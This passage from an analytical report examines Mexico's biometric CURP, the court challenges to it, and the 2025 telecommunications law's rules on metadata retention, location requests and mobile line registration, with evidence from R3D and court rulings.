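People who disappeared before the reform are the largest group for whom the fingerprints offer little help. They never enrolled and cannot now authorise a transfer of their fingerprints under article 91 Bis. Mexico officially counted about 129,000 missing people in mid-2025. Many of them have an ordinary CURP, and the system could still detect new activity under it, so Wattenbarger slightly overstates the point in calling the platform irrelevant to past cases. Investigators may also be able to ask INE for an individual voter's data under the procedure Sheinbaum described. That would be slower than an automatic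 match, but it would not require a new biometric record for the whole population.

Captors can also keep a victim from appearing in any register. Jorge Verástegui González, whose brother and nephew disappeared in Coahuila in 2009, told Wattenbarger that people who make someone disappear want to hide the victim, not take them to government offices. The platform could still help if a victim reached a hospital or someone used the victim's bank account, but it would have nothing to detect if the victim were locked in a house or buried in an unmarked grave.

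Matching unidentified remains requires usable fingerprints from the body and a record from before the person disappeared. Burned remains or bare bones would need other methods, such as DNA. Migrants without legal status have no CURP, so the platform has no code to search if they disappear. Verástegui said the reform was even worse for these migrants than for Mexicans.

Even when a match is correct, a faster alert would not change much if the prosecutor's office that receives it does not investigate. María Salvadora Coronado, who is searching for her husband, told Wattenbarger that families receive the anonymous notes and do the digging, while prosecutors and the government take credit for the people they find.

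There appears to be no published case of the platform locating a missing person, so the government has yet to show the main benefit it claimed. The programme is young and enrolment is slow, so the platform could still work.

Voluntary enrolment makes that benefit harder to achieve, because the registry cannot later match the fingerprints of people who decline. Compulsory enrolment would improve coverage, but it would also remove the consent Sheinbaum relies on when answering critics.

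### What the families objected to

On 2 July 2025, relatives of missing people and human rights organisations protested outside the Chamber of Deputies. Ana Lucía Lagunes, whose brother Ricardo, a human rights lawyer, disappeared in January 2023, said families felt the government was using them as a pretext for a surveillance system it had already planned. The idea of a biometric CURP was older than the Teuchitlán case. According to Wattenbarger, the World Bank had backed an earlier version, and Presidents Felipe Calderón and Enrique Peña Nieto had proposed similar schemes. The search for missing people therefore seems less likely to be the origin of the idea, but this history does not show that the government's concern was insincere.

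Some relatives feared that the system would put them in danger. Coronado said it would let the government know where they were, what they were doing and what they were buying. She noted that mothers searching for their children had been murdered. Protesters' placards read "Spying is not searching".

After Sheinbaum presented the reform, the government held feedback sessions with collectives and relatives, and the revised law adopted several of their proposals. Official notices may use a missing person's preferred name, which matters to LGBTQI+ people whose documents show another. A missing person's "social family", meaning people close to them without a blood tie, may take part in the search. The law also creates a welfare programme for children and adolescents who have a disappeared relative. None of these measures requires a biometric identity document, so families could welcome them and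 still reject the CURP.

R3D responded that the powers go well beyond the search for missing people. Its researcher Santiago Narváez repeated to Wattenbarger the group's objection to broad access without public supervision. He also told Deutsche Welle that every office or company with access to biometric data would be a possible target for attack. That risk would depend on what data each one can see. A clinic that is only told whether a fingerprint matches is a much smaller target than one that keeps the fingerprint.

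### The biometric CURP in court

Most of the early rulings decided only whether to protect a claimant while the case continued. A provisional suspension lasts until a judge decides whether to grant a definitive one, which can last for the rest of the case. The Yucatán order arose from one person's complaint, although Yucatán Magazine's headline, *Yucatán Court Suspends Biometric CURP Over Private Data Concerns*, could suggest a wider halt.

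| Court | Who sued | Decision | Whom it protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal judge Oswaldo Rivera González, Mexico City | Víctor Manuel Carrillo Solís and Alejandro García Lumbreras | Provisional suspensions | The two claimants |
| Collegiate court for criminal and administrative matters, Yucatán | One citizen | Provisional suspension, after a judge had refused it | That citizen |
| Twenty-Fourth Collegiate Administrative Court, Mexico City | One citizen | Upheld a provisional suspension | That citizen |
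| Twentieth Collegiate Administrative Court, Mexico City | An amparo claimant | Ruled on a suspension and published criteria on "personal digital sovereignty" | At most, that claimant |
| Second Collegiate Administrative Court, Toluca | Two families from the State of Mexico | Allowed a challenge to the law and sent it to the Supreme Court | Nobody yet |

None of the suspensions in the table binds other courts. A court in Querétaro also granted provisional suspensions. In August 2026, a federal judge granted one to Francisco Sánchez Villegas, a deputy from the opposition party Movimiento Ciudadano, according to Omnia's *Logra Francisco Sánchez suspensión contra la CURP biométrica* (2026).

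Carrillo Solís and García Lumbreras argued that the reform could violate their right to data protection, according to El Cronista. Judge Rivera González reasoned that handing over biometric data can be irreversible, while a court can always revoke a suspension. When federal authorities appealed in another case, the Twenty-Fourth Collegiate Court similarly found that without protection the claimant might have to surrender his data before anyone had decided whether the law was constitutional, El Cronista reported. It also held that the suspension did not harm the public interest.

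In a dispute over phone registration, however, another court lifted a suspension because it put searching for missing people and preventing fraud ahead of the claimant's privacy, El Cronista reported. That ruling did not settle constitutionality either.

The Twentieth Collegiate Court went further in criteria published on 26 June 2026, describing "personal digital sovereignty" as an emerging human right against biometric monitoring. The court reasoned that a leaked fingerprint or iris scan does permanent harm, so ordinary data protection is not enough and people need effective control over their biological and behavioural identity. Szymanski (2026), in *Personal Digital Sovereignty In Mexico And The Biometric CURP*, explains that this is an isolated thesis, which other judges may consult but need not follow. The court did not decide whether article 91 Bis is constitutional.

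The Toluca case could produce that decision. Several judges had dismissed amparos, reasoning that publishing the reform did not by itself affect anyone. The government's claim that the document is voluntary helped it here, because a voluntary document that still lacks working systems seems to injure nobody. On 23 April 2026 the Toluca court disagreed and held that people have a legitimate interest in challenging the law from the day it takes effect. It held that the deadlines for building the platform applied to the government and did not delay the law's entry into force. The court found no precedent and sent the case to the Supreme Court, which admitted it on 25 June.

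In October the Supreme Court ordered lower courts to postpone rulings on amparos against the reform until it sets a common criterion. unomásuno's *Ordena SCJN aplazar fallos sobre CURP biométrica hasta fijar criterio* (2026) reported 145 related cases on 22 October. Since amparo rulings can no longer have general effects, a win for the two families would leave the reform in force, but lower courts could apply the same reasoning to other claimants' cases.

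The families brought the case that reached the Supreme Court, and R3D is not among the named claimants in these rulings. R3D's suits, announced in September 2025, may be among the 145, but unomásuno does not list them.

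## Phone registration and location data: the claims and the evidence

Public debate about the July 2025 telecommunications law often conflates three separate provisions. The first requires phone companies to keep metadata on every user for two years. The second lets authorities obtain those records and have a company locate a phone in real time. The third, the only one that is new in the 2025 law, requires each mobile line to be registered to an identified person or company.

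| Power | 2014 law | 2025 law |
|---|---|---|
| Companies retain metadata for 24 months | Article 190 | Article 183 |
| Authorities obtain stored metadata and real-time location | Articles 189 and 190 | Articles 182 and 183 |
| Companies link each mobile line to an identified user | None originally; Congress added PANAUT in 2021 and the Supreme Court struck it down in 2022 | Articles 103 and 164 |

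The older law is the Congreso de la Unión's *Ley Federal de Telecomunicaciones y Radiodifusión* (2014), published on 14 July that year. Pietrasanta cites articles 182 and 183 of this law, but those are the numbers in the 2025 law. R3D gives the right numbers in its brief on the committee text, and SinEmbargo's *Ley de Telecomunicaciones y Llave MX* (2025) prints the old article 190 beside article 183 of the bill. The error does not affect Pietrasanta's argument, because the guide correctly dates the duties to 2014.

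The 2014 text let authorities locate "mobile communication equipment", while the new text refers to "terminal equipment", which could cover other connected devices.

### What phone companies keep

Article 183, as published by the Cámara de Diputados, requires companies to record the subscriber's name and address, the type of communication, the number contacted, and the date, time and duration. They must also keep the codes that identify the handset and the subscriber, the place where the line was first activated, and the line's geographical position. The list does not include the content of calls and messages, and under the same article only a federal judge may authorise interception.

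For the first 12 months, companies must hold the records in systems that can deliver them to authorities in real time. For the next 12 months, companies may move the records to storage but must deliver them within 48 hours of a request.

R3D objects to companies retaining the data at all, regardless of who later sees it. Almost none of the people whose records companies store have any link to a crime, and the retention requirement makes no exception for a journalist's sources or a defence lawyer's clients. R3D relies on two judgments of the European Union's Court of Justice, *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014) and *Watson* (2016), which found general and indiscriminate retention disproportionate. It also cites a 2020 study by the European Parliament's research service, which by R3D's account found that not having a retention requirement had no statistically relevant effect on the investigation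 of crime.

The European judgments do not bind Mexican courts. Ruling on an amparo that R3D brought, Mexico's Supreme Court accepted in 2016 that traffic data can reveal a person's habits, activities and relationships. But the retention duty stayed in force, and Congress carried it into the new law.

### How a location request works

Suppose a prosecutor investigating a fraud wants to know where a suspect's phone is. The request should go like this:

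1. The head of the prosecutor's office designates the officials who handle such requests, in a notice in the official gazette.
2. The prosecutor asks a federal control judge, who supervises criminal investigations, to authorise the measure. Article 303 of the national code of criminal procedure makes this the general rule.
3. The office sends the company a written order that states its legal basis and reasons.
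4. The company, which must have staff on call at all hours, locates the phone or hands over the stored records.

The telecommunications law covers the designation, the written order and the company's response. It mentions a judge only for interception, and otherwise refers to "the terms established by law". A company that reads only articles 182 and 183 would not learn that it should expect a judge's authorisation.

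An exception in article 303 lets prosecutors order a company to provide data without first asking a judge. It applies when someone's life or physical safety is in danger, when the object of the crime is at risk, or in cases of unlawful detention, kidnapping, extortion or organised crime. The prosecutor must inform a judge within 48 hours of the company complying, and the judge can ratify the order in whole or in part, or revoke it. By then the prosecutor already has the data, so the review works as a deterrent only if prosecutors submit their requests and face consequences when they do not.

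The law is also vague about who may request data, referring to security, prosecution and justice bodies without naming them. The Supreme Court's 2016 ruling tried to define the competent authorities, but R3D argues that the statute itself should make clear who they are.

The published Articles 182 and 183 do not include the "intelligence bodies" that Data Cívica and its co-signatories found in a late draft. The intelligence agency could still claim to be a security body, and the intelligence law gives it a separate way to obtain these records.

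### The evidence of abuse

R3D's best evidence against these powers comes from how officials used them under the 2014 law. Its January 2025 study, *El Estado de la Vigilancia*, continued work the group published in 2016 and 2018. R3D filed freedom-of-information requests with the authorities, then compared the answers with figures from phone companies, the government's transparency platform and the federal courts.

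For 2016 to 2019, the authorities admitted that at least 57.3% of the requests they reported had no prior judicial approval. Of those, 76.7% invoked the urgent exception in article 303, and 39.5% of the urgent requests were never even partially ratified, according to R3D's brief. Out of every 100 requests, about 44 used the exception, and about 17 of those went unratified. Another 13 had no prior judicial approval and did not invoke the exception.

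The law permits urgent requests, so not all of the 44 are abuses, but the 13 are harder to defend. The unratified 17 could include measures that a judge rejected or that prosecutors never submitted, though R3D says there are signs that prosecutors failed to submit a significant number.

The true figures may be worse, because the authorities' own counts are unreliable. The federal prosecutor's office told R3D that it had made 10,444 requests for stored data in 2016 and 7,073 in 2017. Phone companies reported 13,052 and 12,160 from the same office. The state figures for 2020 are more erratic still:

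| State prosecutor's office | Requests on the transparency platform | Requests reported to R3D |
|---|---|---|
| Hidalgo | 3,988 | 116 |
| State of Mexico | 1,728 | 37 |
| Tamaulipas | 1,578 | 586 |
| Guanajuato | 21 | 96 |

Discrepancies this large could come from secrecy, poor record-keeping or different ways of counting. Whatever the cause, nobody outside these offices can tell how often they use the power. Even an accurate count of requests would not show how many people were affected, because one request can cover several lines.

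Companies also reported requests from bodies with no evident authority to make them, including Mexico City's electoral institute, the federal consumer protection agency and the finance ministry. In tens of thousands of other cases, the companies did not identify the body that made the request.

Two cases show how the urgent exception can be used against people who are not suspects in any ordinary sense. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that Mexico City's prosecutors had obtained phone records, text messages and location data of politicians from both the governing party and the opposition. The prosecutors told the phone company Telcel that the data were for investigations into kidnappings and disappearances. In the other case, the federal organised crime unit placed the journalist Marcela Turati, the forensic anthropologist Mercedes Doretti and the human rights defender Ana Lorena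 Delgadillo in a file on members of a criminal group. The women had been supporting victims' families. The unit obtained their phone records and locations without a judge's authorisation, along with the personal data Turati had given to get a passport.

Between 2016 and 2023, judges approved, at least in part, an average of 78% of the requests for stored data that they reviewed, and refused 17.2%. Judges therefore did not approve requests automatically, which supports R3D's case for requiring their approval, although the refusal rate cannot show whether the approvals were sound.

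### The National Guard's access to phone data

R3D says that the National Guard could avoid this check under its new law. R3D acknowledged in its brief that, before the 2025 reform, the Guard's law generally required a judge's prior authorisation for stored data. Pietrasanta argues that article 9, section XXVI, of the new law removes this requirement for both metadata and location, through a change described in the guide as ambiguous. Data Cívica makes the same claim in its statement but does not call the change ambiguous.

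The Guard's powers depend on whether the requirement for a judge's approval is "ambiguous" or "eliminated". If the section merely doesn't mention a judge, the Guard would still have to follow article 303 when it works on a criminal investigation under a prosecutor, and a court could apply the general rule to its other work. R3D has good reason to want an express requirement restored to the Guard's own law, because it would be most useful in the Guard's crime prevention work, where there may be no prosecutor or open case. But Pietrasanta's own wording does not support the claim that the Guard may now lawfully track any phone without a judge's approval.

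### PANAUT and the Supreme Court

Mexico had already tried to combine phone registration with biometric data. A decree of 16 April 2021 created PANAUT, the national register of mobile phone users, and put the Federal Telecommunications Institute, then the telecommunications regulator, in charge of it.

Each user had to provide their full name, nationality, official photo ID number or CURP, proof of address and biometric data. The decree let the regulator decide which biometrics to collect. Anyone who refused could not get a mobile line, or would lose an existing one with no right to have it reactivated. Security and justice authorities could consult the register, and the decree did not require a judge's order.

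A group of senators and INAI, the former data protection institute, challenged the decree in the Supreme Court. R3D filed a friend-of-the-court brief with 12 other organisations, including Article 19, Access Now and Privacy International. García Muñoz signed the brief, *Acción de Inconstitucionalidad 82/2021 y su acumulada 86/2021*, as R3D's director. It argued that compulsory collection of sensitive data failed every part of the proportionality test, and that Congress must settle the substance of a limit on privacy in the law itself and cannot leave it to an agency.

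The court struck down the register on 26 April 2022. According to Pietrasanta's summary, the judges first set consent aside, because a person who must hand over data to keep a phone has no real choice. They found that the register severely affected privacy, because the combined data would allow precise conclusions about people's lives and the decree set no limit on how long the data could be kept.

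They then applied the proportionality test:

- **Aim:** fighting crime was legitimate.
- **Suitability:** the register would help to some extent.
- **Necessity:** the register failed, because the state had less intrusive options, including no general register at all.

The court added that the authorities should have assessed the effect on data protection beforehand. R3D had also raised this duty, but that does not prove its brief persuaded the judges.

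### How the new register differs

In early 2025, the newspaper Reforma reported a government proposal for the federal digital agency to develop and run the registration platform, much as the regulator would have run PANAUT. Under the law Congress later passed and the guidelines the CRT issued in December 2025, the companies hold the information instead.

| | PANAUT (2021) | Register under article 103 (2025) |
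|---|---|---|
| Data | Name, nationality, identification number or CURP, address, biometrics | Official identification containing the CURP; tax number for companies; name, country and passport number for foreigners |
| Who stores them | The telecommunications regulator | Phone companies |
| Biometrics | Compulsory | Not required or kept, according to the CRT |
| Access by authorities | Direct, with no judge mentioned | By request to the company, under articles 182 and 183 |
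| Refusal | No line, or permanent cancellation | Suspension, except for emergency and public assistance calls |

These differences weaken the comparison with PANAUT, but it still partly holds. Consent is still a condition of having a working phone, and the register still covers everyone, which was one of the features the court thought the state could avoid. But the court objected strongly to biometrics and to data going straight to the state, and the new law has neither. A judge could reasonably uphold article 103 without departing from the 2022 judgment.

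The practical effect of registration depends on the metadata that companies already keep. Article 183 requires them to record a subscriber's name, but the Comisión Reguladora de Telecomunicaciones noted in a 2026 ruling that companies had not collected identity data for most prepaid lines. If a company holds two years of call and location records from an anonymous prepaid phone, registering the line links those records to a named person.

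### Does a phone line require the biometric CURP?

Pietrasanta says that article 103 obliges companies to tie each line to its owner through the biometric CURP. The documents support the CRT on this point. The article, which the CRT quotes in full in its ruling, requires an official ID that contains "the CURP". It does not mention biometrics, and the CRT bars companies from demanding them.

Pietrasanta's guide is dated December 2025, the month the CRT published its guidelines, but still describes them as pending. Its reading was therefore a forecast of how the regulator would apply the law. The forecast could still come true, because the ban on demanding biometrics is in the CRT's own guidelines, which it can amend without a vote in Congress. R3D identified the same weakness in PANAUT, where an agency would have chosen the biometrics.

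### Does registration reduce crime?

According to El Cronista's *Evita que el gobierno bloquee tu línea telefónica*, the CRT and the digital agency want to end the anonymity that criminals exploit. El Cronista's *Cambian los celulares en México* names extortion and kidnapping as the main targets. The reasoning is that when an extortionist calls a shopkeeper, investigators can start with the name registered to the number. Registration could also deter people who would otherwise use their own phones for fraud.

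José Flores, who edited R3D's December guide, argued in June 2026 that criminals would turn to stolen phones, black-market SIM cards and false identities. If he is right, the crimes would continue, but the lines would lead investigators to other people. Someone whose identity a criminal had used to register a line could become the first suspect.

The argument draws on research by the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association. In a 2016 report on prepaid SIM cards, the GSMA said there was no empirical evidence that compulsory registration directly reduces crime. It has also pointed to an earlier Mexican register, which Mexico started in 2009 and repealed about three years later, after an assessment found that it had not helped to prevent, investigate or prosecute the crimes it targeted.

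This evidence puts the burden of proof on the government, but it has limits. Operators pay much of the cost of registration, so their association has a financial interest in the answer. A lack of evidence that registration works is also weaker than evidence that it does not, and the earlier Mexican register may have failed because of poor identity checks. The new system partly protects people against false registrations. *Identificación de líneas móviles y datos biométricos* (Sagaón and Chacón, 2026) explains that companies must let people consult and unlink the lines registered to them. A person can therefore remove an unfamiliar line from her name, but only if she checks.

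The law also contains narrower tools against the same crimes. Article 183 requires companies to suspend stolen phones, share lists of them, block signals inside prisons, and cut off lines when an authority orders the cutoff to stop a crime. Blocking a prison's signal stops inmates from making extortion calls and does not require identifying millions of other users. If such measures worked well, the general register would be harder to justify under the necessity test. The government would need to show what registration adds to them, for instance by comparing how many extortion cases police solve before and after it.

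### The register in 2026

The duty to link lines took effect on 9 January 2026. By 13 May, companies had linked about 48 million of some 144.6 million lines, or one in three. That figure may include customers who did not register themselves. Three companies had asked the regulator, the CRT, whether customers with monthly contracts needed to register again, and it decided that they did not, since the companies had identified them when they signed up. The ruling applies to all operators, so the need to register falls mainly on prepaid users.

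In June, with most lines still unlinked, the final deadline was extended to 31 December, with suspensions staggered from August by the last digit of the phone number. Possible causes of the slow uptake include distrust, inconvenience and people ignoring the messages. Because uptake was slow, the register was too incomplete for most of its first year to provide a fair test of its effect on crime.

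The courts have not settled whether the duty is lawful, and decisions in March and June 2026 favored different sides. One court lifted a suspension that had protected a phone user.

Even a final victory in an amparo case would protect fewer people than the 2022 ruling against PANAUT. That ruling came from an action of unconstitutionality, which can annul a law for everyone, whereas an amparo now protects only the person who brings it. INAI could file actions of unconstitutionality, but it no longer exists. Senators still can, but they need a third of the chamber, and only 33 of the 128 voted against the telecommunications law.
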